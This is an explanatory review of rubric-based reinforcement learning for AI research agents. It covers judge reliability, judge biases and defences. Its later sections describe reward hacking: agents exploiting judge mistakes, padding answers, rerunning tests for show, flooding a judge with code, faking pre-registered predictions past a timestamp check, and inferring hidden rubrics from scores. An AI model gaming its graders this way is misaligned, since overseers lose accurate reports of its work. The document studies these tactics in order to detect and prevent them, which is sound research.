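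judge's errors on this stage and later ones, weighted as in the return + judge's error on the final answer < useful signal that the final score leaves out

Intuitively, assigning credit to individual steps helps most when good plans often end in bad reports, or bad plans in good ones, because the final score is then a poor measure of the plan. If plans and reports nearly always succeed or fail together, the benefit is smaller, and a fairly small error by the judge can cancel it.

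A judge's scoring errors matter only when they are related to the agent's behaviour, such as overrating long plans. Adding 0.1 to every score does no harm, because the extra 0.1 cancels out when the attempts are compared.

A team can't check the condition directly, because nobody knows the true quality of each stage. The proof also leaves out the normalisation that RubricEM uses and assumes that the weighted stage scores, if accurate, would measure what the team wants.

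A team can test whether the judge infers the quality of the plan from the quality of the report. Li and colleagues hid the final answer and had the judge repeat 2,045 verdicts on the earlier stages. It gave the same verdict 89.9% of the time, so it was mostly grading the stages themselves, though it could have made the same mistakes both times.

DRACO's results suggest that judge error matters. The median step is cited by only one criterion, so a single wrong verdict can move a step from full credit to none. On the harder tasks, adding step credit to the fixed rubric reduced the share the agent solved in all three attempts from 45.6% to 41.9%. When the agent's own model replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, DRACO's score on the standard tasks fell from 85.3% to 81.1%, the same score as a plain fixed rubric judged by GPT-5.4.

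A compromise is to use finer credit only where it is likely to help. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines an advantage for the whole run with a noisier one for each step, and weights the two at each step according to the probability the model assigned to the text it wrote there. On simulated household and shopping tasks, the method had the highest average success rate of those compared.

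Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that better final results do not prove that the credit went to the right steps. To check this, a team could ask experts to mark the steps that helped or hurt in a sample of runs and compare their marks with the judge's citations.

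## How reliable rubric grades are

Teams usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of experts, but this comparison only partly shows whether the grades are reliable. The experts may disagree with each other, leaving the judge no clear standard to match. The judge may disagree with experts who do agree. Or the judge and the experts may agree on a grade that has little to do with the quality of the research.

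### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is percentage agreement, the share of verdicts on which two graders agree. It is misleading when most verdicts are the same. Suppose experts grade 100 criteria and pass 90 of them. A judge that passes all 100 without reading anything agrees with the experts 90% of the time but misses all 10 failures.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

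Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each kept its pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Here the experts pass 90% and the judge passes 100%, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

Macro-F1 deals with the same problem differently. It starts with an F1 score for each possible verdict. For "failed", precision is the share of the judge's failures that the experts also failed, and recall is the share of the experts' failures that the judge found:

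F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of these scores, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. The table adds a second judge, which finds six of the ten failures and wrongly fails four of the 90 passes.

| Measure | Judge that passes everything | Judge that finds six failures |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 |
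| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

A team that uses a judge as a gate needs to know how many violations the judge misses and how many honest runs it fails. Neither kappa nor macro-F1 distinguishes between these two kinds of mistake.

### How far experts agree with each other

Experts often disagree about whether research is good. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gave 10% of submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of those papers, and rerunning the process would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. A smaller experiment in 2014 had a similar result. Both 2021 committees rejected most of the papers they read, so they would often have agreed by chance, and the figures imply a kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of only about 0.35.

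Experts agree much more when they apply specific criteria to small pieces of work. In Wu and colleagues' study of everyday agent tasks, expert annotators reached a kappa of 0.874. Judging whether an agent opened a relevant page is easier than judging whether a paper deserves to be published. The annotators also had written descriptions of each score level and practised together on five turns first. Such practice makes grades more consistent, but it can't show that the rubric measures the right things.

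The paper isn't entirely clear about who produced the 0.874. One passage attributes it to the experts who wrote the first rubrics, and another to the three annotators who tested the judge.

### How far judges agree with experts

The next table compares judges with people who graded the same work. The kappa for Shi and colleagues is calculated from their published counts.

| Judge | Who graded by hand | What the study compared | Agreement |
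|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Three experts | 200 scores on 50 turns of everyday tasks | Kappa 0.851 |
| Sharma and colleagues, met or not met | Nine experts | Criteria for 303 research reports | Macro-F1 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Sharma and colleagues, with "partly met" | The same nine | The same reports | Macro-F1 0.53 to 0.57 |
| *PaperBench* | Human graders | Partial replications of five papers | Macro-F1 0.83 |
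| Shi and colleagues | A benchmark's own auditors | 90 research runs, cheated or not | Kappa about 0.5 |

The judge's 0.851 is slightly below the experts' agreement with one another, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Wu and colleagues compared the judge with the average of three experts, and averaging cancels some of each person's errors. The judge agreed with the experts most on whether a turn served the goal (0.872) and least on whether the agent had verified its results (0.829). When it disagreed, the difference was at most one score level in 87% of cases. The sample was small, at fifty turns, and none came from a research project.

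Sharma and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges of research reports. Agreement fell by almost 20 points when "partly met" was allowed as a third verdict. Part of this fall is due to chance, because random guessing scores about 0.5 with two verdicts and about 0.33 with three. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, agreement still fell from roughly 0.5 to 0.3, so partial credit does seem to make agreement worse.

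Agreement also depended on the wording of the criteria. Adding short examples to each criterion raised agreement by one to three points. When a language model rewrote and expanded the criteria, macro-F1 dropped to between 0.51 and 0.56, barely better than guessing.

Shi and colleagues' system for detecting cheating shows why evaluations should count both missed cheating and false alarms. It caught 10 of the 11 cheating runs but also flagged 13 others, at least 12 of which the auditors had cleared. Some of these flags may be correct, because the auditors looked only for test items in the training data and for forbidden models, while the system also counts other violations, such as choosing a random seed by its score. The system looks useful for selecting runs for a person to inspect, but using it to cancel rewards might punish a fair number of honest runs.

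Judges find broad questions harder. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two annotators chose between a model's research proposal and a reference proposal. The judges made the same choice in 46 of 60 cases for likely citation impact and 43 of 60 for originality, compared with about 30 expected by chance.

### Whether the judge repeats itself

A language model can give different verdicts on the same run because its output is partly random. Shi and colleagues had the same judge score runs twice, and the median change was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a different model as the judge, the median change was 0.08.

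Whether 0.04 is small depends on the differences the team wants to detect. On the grade for evidence, four of the six models in the study averaged between 0.65 and 0.67. Averaging over a dozen runs reduces random error but doesn't remove a preference that the judge applies to every run.

Lee and colleagues had two judges grade 52 research submissions from their benchmark four times each. The percentages show how often all four gradings agreed.

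| Decision | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion of the direction rubric | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| One criterion of the integrity rubric | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Whether the submission passes on integrity | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| The submission's overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Claude was more consistent on single criteria but less consistent on whole submissions. A submission passes on integrity only if it meets every criterion, so one changed verdict can reverse the result. If a rubric had 20 criteria and the judge were consistent on each one 95% of the time, independently, all 20 verdicts would stay the same in only 36% of cases. In practice, many changes don't affect the result because the submission has already failed another criterion. A larger share of Claude's changes were on criteria that decided the result.

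GPT-6 Astra was also 100% consistent on whether a submission passed on both integrity and completeness, but only because it never passed one. Even a judge with real consistency can be inaccurate, since it can misread the same log in the same way four times.

### What judges favour

Random errors partly cancel out over many runs, but biases don't. Judges appear to have a strong bias in favour of text written by AI. Researchers at Meta removed sections from published computer-science papers and had a model write replacements. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges preferred the AI-written section to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the models involved.

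Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news article about an earlier Meta blog post on the work, describes the design in more detail. The judge saw each pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever came first, and the AI-written replacements had to stay within about 15% of the original's length. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the AI-written section won every comparison. The rubrics tended to penalise the experts for deliberate omissions and to reward broad coverage and fluent prose.

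Meta's team then revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher. Over seven rounds, those sections went from 4.2 points behind to 2.76 points ahead on papers held back for testing. The test used only five papers, though, and a rubric revised this way might reward human style instead of quality.

Preferring the AI's section is an error only if the expert's section was better. The human readers Novaknown describes compared a newly trained AI writer with the untrained one, so they didn't test this. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared human and AI drafts of literature reviews. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but an AI judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's drafts 2490. Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses in paired comparisons. The judge agreed more closely with the experts on whether a review covered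 the expected papers, where its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with theirs.

Both studies concern finished writing, but a judge that reads trajectories also reads a lot of prose in plans, log entries and reports. It could easily favour an agent that writes fluently about mediocre experiments.

Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports from two of their three agents scored somewhat higher, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score. This could be because the judge gives higher scores for length itself or because longer reports meet more criteria.

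*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, separates these explanations with a statistical model in which each score depends on the work, the grader and the combination of the two. Suppose experts give short reports an average of 0.60 and long ones 0.65, while the judge gives them 0.65 and 0.85. According to the experts, the long reports are better by 0.05. The judge scores short reports 0.05 too high and long ones 0.20 too high, so its bias towards length is 0.15.

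The same statistical model can estimate whether a judge favours reports from a particular language model. It is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each bias and shows when there are too few human grades to tell. It also estimates how good the agents are after allowing for these biases, so a team doesn't need a separate study to check its judge. It still treats the human grades as the standard, so it can't correct a preference that experts share with the judge.

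Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Wu and colleagues regraded the same runs with four models, and scores from each pair of models had an average correlation of 0.81. The highest correlation, 0.87, was between two versions of Gemini. Models from the same developer may make the same mistakes. Correlation also doesn't measure constant differences, so if one judge always scores 0.1 higher than another, their scores still correlate perfectly.

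### Whether a high grade means good research

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can reward the wrong things if the rubric leaves out what matters. Lee and colleagues' rubrics covered most of the criticisms that scientists made of the AI-written papers, but the judge did not always agree with the scientists on those points.

| What the scientists criticised | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Covered, and the judge agreed |
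|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to meet the goal | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The grades were therefore a good guide to whether a paper met the scientists' stated conditions, but they reflected less than half of the criticisms about quality and impact. The test also provides little evidence of how often the judge wrongly failed a paper on a criterion, because it starts from criticisms. A judge that failed every paper on every criterion would have agreed with all the criticisms its rubric covered.

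Another test of a process grade is whether it goes with good results. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark from MiroMind, compares 13 systems that search the web and write reports. The process grade covers qualities such as breadth of search, depth of analysis and handling of weak evidence. The outcome score averages a grade for the report and the share of its claims that are correct. On 70 text-only tasks, MiroMind found a correlation of 0.88 between the two scores and called process quality a reliable predictor of outcome.

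Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because half of the process grade depends on how well the process matches the final report. The published scores give a correlation of about 0.86 for the whole process grade, close to the reported figure, and about 0.78 for the half that covers only the process. OpenAI models did all the grading, so a shared bias could raise both scores. The sample is also small, with 13 systems, three of them MiroMind's own. If the 13 were a random sample, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.64 to 0.96.

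A larger problem is that a correlation across systems doesn't show that better process causes better results. A system built on a stronger model will probably both search more carefully and write more accurate reports, even if the careful searching doesn't improve the reports. Suppose a strong agent has two runs with process grades of 0.7 and 0.9, and both get an outcome score of 0.8. A weak agent has two runs with process grades of 0.4 and 0.6, and both score 0.5. The agent with the higher average process grade also has the higher average outcome score, but neither agent scored higher on its run with the better process. Training either agent to earn higher process grades might not improve its outcome scores.

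Qwen-3.5-Plus, one of the 13 systems, also breaks the pattern. It ranked third on the half of the grade that measures only process, but ninth on outcome. It did badly on the other half of the grade, which suggests that much of what it found never reached the report.

Process and outcome scores are less strongly correlated across single runs than across system averages. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 for single runs, which means process scores account for about a fifth of the variation in outcome scores. Some of that correlation may reflect differences between strong and weak models and between easy and hard tasks, since the figure combines them all.

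The training experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect. Models trained on successful runs with high process grades did better than models trained on randomly chosen successful runs. But the runs came from three different models, so choosing runs with high grades may partly have meant choosing runs from the best model to learn from. A cleaner test would use one agent and one set of tasks. It would require a step, such as running the baseline, in a random half of the runs and compare the two halves' results on new data.

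MiroMind also had people rank systems, and their ranking nearly matched the benchmark's, agreeing on the order of about 95% of pairs (Kendall's tau = 0.91). Rankings use scores averaged over many tasks, so many of the judge's errors cancel out. In training, each reward depends on a single run, so a judge that is accurate enough to rank systems can still be too noisy to provide rewards.

### Checks before training on a rubric

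Before training on the classifier rubric, a team could collect about 40 finished runs, making sure that some contain violations, and then do the following:

- **Compare experts.** Two experts grade the runs separately, and the team calculates kappa for each criterion. If they disagree about whether an agent reported its failed attempts, the team should rewrite that criterion before blaming the judge.
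- **Count both kinds of error.** This matters most for gates. If the judge catches all of 20 real violations, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, so a handful of examples isn't enough.
- **Grade each run several times.** GRPO compares runs of the same task, so the team should compare changes on regrading with the differences within each group. If four runs score 0.70, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75 and regrading moves a typical score by 0.04, their order is largely luck.
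- **Edit some runs.** Longer log entries and smoother prose should leave the grade alone, while a second use of the test set should lower it.
- **Try another developer's model as the judge.** Experts can then look at the runs on which the two judges differ most.

The team should also check whether higher process grades go to better research. It could take pairs of runs by the same agent, with similar accuracy but different process grades, and compare their classifiers' accuracy on new pictures. An expert who hasn't seen the grades could also say which run's conclusions they would trust. If the higher-graded runs do no better on either test, the rubric may still be useful for enforcing the team's own conventions, but the team has little reason to expect that training on it will improve the research.

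These checks cover the runs the agent produces before training. The team should repeat them on new runs as training proceeds, because the agent will be learning what the judge rewards.

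## How agents game rubrics and judges

A model trained on rubric grades can raise its grades in two ways without doing better work. It can exploit the judge's mistakes, or it can satisfy a correctly applied rubric that leaves out something important. The classifier rubric, for example, requires the report to list every experiment that did not improve the classifier. If the agent writes only that "several other settings did not help" and the judge passes it, the judge has made a mistake. If the agent lists every failure but buries the main result under dozens of trivial experiments, the judge is right to pass it. A better judge would not help in that case, because the rubric has no criterion against padding.

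Most experiments on this problem grade answers to questions, not research runs, so applying them to research agents takes some inference.

### Exploiting the judge's mistakes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two problems separately. They used GRPO to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were never used as the reward.

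The team chose the training judges by comparing candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority vote on answers to 1,000 questions in each field. The percentages are shares of all verdicts.

| Judge | Agreed with panel, medical | Agreed with panel, science | Wrongly passed, medical | Wrongly passed, science | Wrongly failed, medical | Wrongly failed, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
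| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B, the judge Zheng and colleagues used for SciLENS, wrongly passed about a third of all criteria here. It may have done better on their rubrics.

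During training, the team measured how much of what the model had just learned was false credit. Every 25 steps, they tested the model on 300 questions and calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of newly passed criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly passed criteria

A criterion is newly passed if the training judge passes it now but failed it at the previous checkpoint. If 20 criteria of equal weight are newly passed and nine of them are rejected by all three panel members, the rate is 45%. The measure is conservative because a criterion doesn't count towards the rate if even one panel member passes it.

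| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the larger versions, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% on medical questions and rose by about 25 percentage points.

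A rising rate could mean that the model was getting better at fooling the judge, or that it was running out of real improvements while the judge kept making the same number of mistakes. Results on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics by physicians, are stronger evidence of harm. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward was still rising. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain.

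The two judges had performed much more similarly on ordinary answers. Against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field, GPT-OSS-120B reached a macro-F1 of 0.80, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.76 on medicine and 0.75 on science. On research reports, Sharma and colleagues' judges reached about the same scores as GPT-4o-mini had on these answers, although with different rubrics and graders, so they too might fail as a training reward.

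Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of 53,447 false credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples in the table are invented.

| Judge's mistake | Share | Possible example in the classifier task |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting only part of what a criterion requires | 36.0% | The report gives the average over three seeds but not the spread |
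| Treating something unstated as if it were there | 34.6% | The agent never logs a hypothesis, but the judge infers one from the code |
| Accepting something related to the requirement | 29.4% | The agent runs a different standard classifier as its baseline |

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the share of each type was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. In 32.9% of false credits, the answer met only one of two joint requirements, which is another reason to give each criterion a single requirement.

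Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the team also looked for a warning signal in the trained model's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the prompt, had the model write ten answers to each question, and calculated how probable the model found those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

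The gap is normally negative, because these answers are more probable when the model is given the rubric. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped closing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training judge's scores kept rising. A team could therefore stop training when the gap stops closing.

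The signal shows that the model has stopped improving, but not why. It also depends on the model writing good answers when given the rubric, so it would probably not be useful for an agent that cannot design a good experiment even with it.

### Satisfying an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the one trained under GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them.

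Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers became almost three times as long. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% covered correctness or things to avoid. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

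The "rubric-free" judges, however, were instructed to score conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors. This put long answers at a disadvantage, and experts did not compare the two models' answers. The loss of factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste. The team did not retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics, so the link to the rubrics' emphasis on presence is only a correlation.

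A rubric can also reward a false conclusion directly. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence gave no figure and included no trials on preventing infection. One criterion in the rubric gave full marks for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that there were no trials. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100, while an honest one scored 36.

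Across 150 such questions, rubrics from 11 models scored an unsupported answer at least as high as the honest one in 8% to 26% of cases. On 45 especially hard questions, rubrics that followed a careful statement of what the evidence allowed never did so. These rates depend heavily on how the team detects unsupported answers. With one set of rubrics and answers, changing only the checking model's setup moved the rate from 33% to 76%. A research rubric could have the same flaw if it gives credit for "no effect" when an experiment was too small to detect one.

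### Which shortcuts a model finds

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge to see when a model would start exploiting them. Their environment, CHERRL, scores each answer with an ordinary judge and adds a bonus of 0.5 if a second judge finds a chosen feature, such as self-praise, so the researchers can track the ordinary score and the bonus separately. They dated the start of hacking to the training step when the reward had diverged from the ordinary score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

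| Feature that earned the bonus | Start of hacking, instruction following | Start of hacking, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | None observed | Step 68 |
| A particular format | Step 301 | None observed |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The bonus was the same size in every run, so its size cannot explain why the model exploited some features sooner than others. In both fields, the model began exploiting a feature sooner if the feature had appeared relatively often in good answers early in training. Training then reinforced the feature along with the good work. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, which may be why it took so long to spread. This pattern was seen in only six runs of one small model, Qwen3-4B.

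The damage also varied. On a test of instruction following, the original model scored 31.7. It scored 33.3 after training without a planted bias, but 23.7 after learning to praise itself. On medical questions, the models that learned to use particular words or blessings scored slightly higher than the original model but lower than the one trained without a bias. A team that checks only for improvement over the original model could miss this kind of hacking.

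Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied flaws that judges already have. Some judges of mathematics answers accept a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. Training can reinforce such a trick only if the model tries it and the judge accepts it, so the researchers predicted which trick would spread first from:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses that use the trick × chance that the judge accepts it

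Suppose the model writes 256 responses per step. A trick that appears in 2% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5% and that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about one, so the more common trick should spread sooner even though the judge accepts the rarer one more often. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the trick with the highest exposure spread first. The trick that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six of those runs.

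In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploitation happened only on hard problems. If one of eight attempts earns a reward, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 if six do. A trick that works when every honest attempt fails is therefore strongly reinforced. Research tasks are often hard in this way, so they may be especially vulnerable. But Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks by fine-tuning the model on examples of them. Before this fine-tuning, the model used any of the tricks in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and runs without planted examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

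An agent can also deliberately work out a judge's preferences without any training. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, a study from the company Fulcrum, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) told agents to do this. Each agent wrote instructions for a smaller model that produced poems, and a judge scored the poems with a hidden rubric. The agent could see only the scores, and only a limited number of them.

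An agent running Claude Fable 5 had up to 1,000 scores to work out a rubric based on Milton's style. It compared broad styles, tested individual features, combined those that helped, and checked some of its conclusions by reversing them. It used fewer than 500 scores and closed 91% of the gap between instructions written without seeing the rubric and instructions written with the rubric in view. Agents generally did better with more scores, although Fable 5 stopped improving at the largest budget.

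Learning the judge's preferences was the assigned task, so this was not reward hacking. But the result shows that hiding a rubric gives limited protection if the agent can submit work repeatedly and see its grade.

### From answers to research process

The best-documented way agents game their graders is by running checks for show. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), software agents trained on test results and on a grade for each stage of their workflow. A language model judged whether a stage met some of the grading conditions, such as repeated attempts to fix and retry. An agent could meet that condition by running the same test command several times.

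The team's full method penalises such behaviour. When they removed the penalty for 30 training steps, the agent repeated commands 66.8% more than the untrained model and also used placeholder commands that did nothing useful. It fixed 49.4% of bugs, compared with 56.0% with the penalty and 44.0% before training. The agent still improved, but gaming appears to have reduced its gain by more than half.

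A research agent might similarly rerun an evaluation that it knows will pass, or write a test that cannot fail. This is an inference, but rubric writers already anticipate it. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) has criteria for tests that would pass even if the code were wrong and for summaries that claim more than the checks showed.

The evidence on needless ablations is less direct. An ablation removes one part of a method to see whether it matters. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found similar padding in explanations. They trained a model to explain why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request. A program could calculate exactly which of the request's ten features determined the decision.

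One version of the reward checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, but not whether all of them mattered. The model learned to cite more features, in one case eight when only three mattered. On new cases its reward reached 0.94, while the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact measure raised quality to 0.87. A criterion that rewards ablations regardless of what each one tests has the same weakness, so an agent might learn to run many pointless ones. None of these studies observed that in a research agent.

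We can also only infer whether training would teach agents to write hypotheses after seeing the result. An agent could get past the timestamp script by running a short pilot inside another program, logging a "prediction" that matches the result and then launching the official job, because the timestamps would be in order. To catch this, the grader would have to count every command that trains or evaluates a classifier, including pilots. An agent could also log predictions too vague to be proven wrong.

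Some agents may attack the judge directly. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an assistant agent that learned during RL to put strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to pass failed work. An extra style check stopped this. Such a check might be harder to write for research logs, which normally contain a lot of code.

An agent can also meet a criterion by leaving something out. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to act safely, deducts 0.6 if the final response contains no reasoning, because the agent might otherwise omit its reasoning to meet the safety criteria.

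### Repairs before training

A stronger judge is the simplest remedy. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced the loss of overall quality, measured without the rubrics, from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science. Some loss remained, however, and the stronger judge costs much more to run.

A team can test a judge before training by giving it pairs of good and bad work and counting how often it ranks the worse one higher. In the access-control study, the reward that overlooked padding made this mistake in 21% of pairs. A language-model judge made it in 9% of pairs on the training distribution, and training against that judge did no measurable harm, although Arunkumar and colleagues tried this only once. Judges that overrated bad work did more damage than those that underrated good work. To test a judge of research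 this way, the team would have to write the bad examples itself, and it might not think of the shortcut that the agent later finds. Measuring exposure, as Lyu and colleagues did, would at least show which known flaws to fix first.

The rubric needs testing as well. RubricArmor, the method in Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, attacks and repairs a rubric before training begins:

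1. A model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion.
2. A separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect.
3. Another model revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks.
4. A reviewer checks that the valid criteria have survived, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds.

On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one pass. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer. Models trained on the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

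The evidence that this reduces gaming is indirect. The trained models kept their lead when the evaluation controlled for length and style, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not track false credit during training. The method also relies on a language model to recognise defects. If the method were applied to research, the attacker would have to produce a whole bad run, such as one with tests that cannot fail, which would take more work than writing a bad answer.

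### Safeguards during training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a random selection of criteria out of the reward at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. All attempts at the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable. Evaluation still uses the full rubric.

The next table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model. The scores come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not supply the reward.

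| Measure | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical score, average of steps 400 to 600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science score, average of steps 400 to 600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Fall in science score from its peak to step 600 | 21.5 | 18.0 | 16.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it, and peak scores were similar with and without dropout. At 60% dropout, the medical score was slightly worse than with none, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover the task. Each setting had only one training run.

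Dropout works less well if several criteria reward nearly the same thing. If three criteria all reward a tidy summary and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout, a variant that drops similar criteria together, improved scores further. For the classifier task, gates should be exempt from dropout, so that an agent that trains on the test pictures never escapes the penalty because a gate happened to be dropped.

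Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which the model's attempts differed most. This did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, possibly because it concentrated training on the criteria that the model was learning to game. RubricEM and DRACO also favour such criteria, but both methods also keep generating new criteria, which may reduce the risk of gaming.

Another safeguard is to give credit only for actions the agent carried out. Shi and colleagues' grader does this for hypotheses and evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a judge that checks each claim against the agent's final files and action log before counting it towards a criterion. This should stop an agent from getting credit for experiments it only describes, but it would not stop the software agents that repeated real commands. The penalty in *Lean4AgenticRL* almost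 eliminated the repetition. An agent cannot gain extra reward from the penalty, because it only subtracts, but it covers only the patterns its designers listed. For tests, a grader could go further by planting a bug and checking whether the agent's test catches it.

A held-out judge, which grades the model during training but never supplies the reward, can reveal gaming that the training judge misses. In the dropout study's medical run without dropout, the held-out judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A constant bias in either judge could not explain this divergence. The held-out judge cost about 20 times as much per token, so the researchers used it only every 20 steps. A held-out judge that applies the same incomplete rubric will miss the same omissions, so a team should also have it compare whole pieces of work without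 the rubric.

Expert spot checks could catch faults that all the language models share, but none of these studies measured how well such checks work during training. The closest evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who compared the panel's verdicts with experts' and found that its unanimous rejections agreed with the experts at a macro-F1 of about 0.80. The experts judged answers from older models, not from a model that had adapted to its judge.

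A small number of expert checks may be very useful if they cover the right cases. If experts review 50 randomly chosen criteria that the agent has newly passed at each checkpoint, they would usually notice a rise in false credit from 39% to 65%, but not a rise of five points. They should also read some whole runs without the rubric, because checking individual criteria cannot reveal what the rubric leaves out.

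### Whether an outcome metric limits gaming

An outcome metric helps discourage gaming the rubric when the gaming lowers the measured result. If the classifier team sets a fixed compute budget, every needless ablation leaves less compute for useful experiments, which lowers accuracy. Extra log entries use almost no compute, so measuring accuracy would do little to discourage them.

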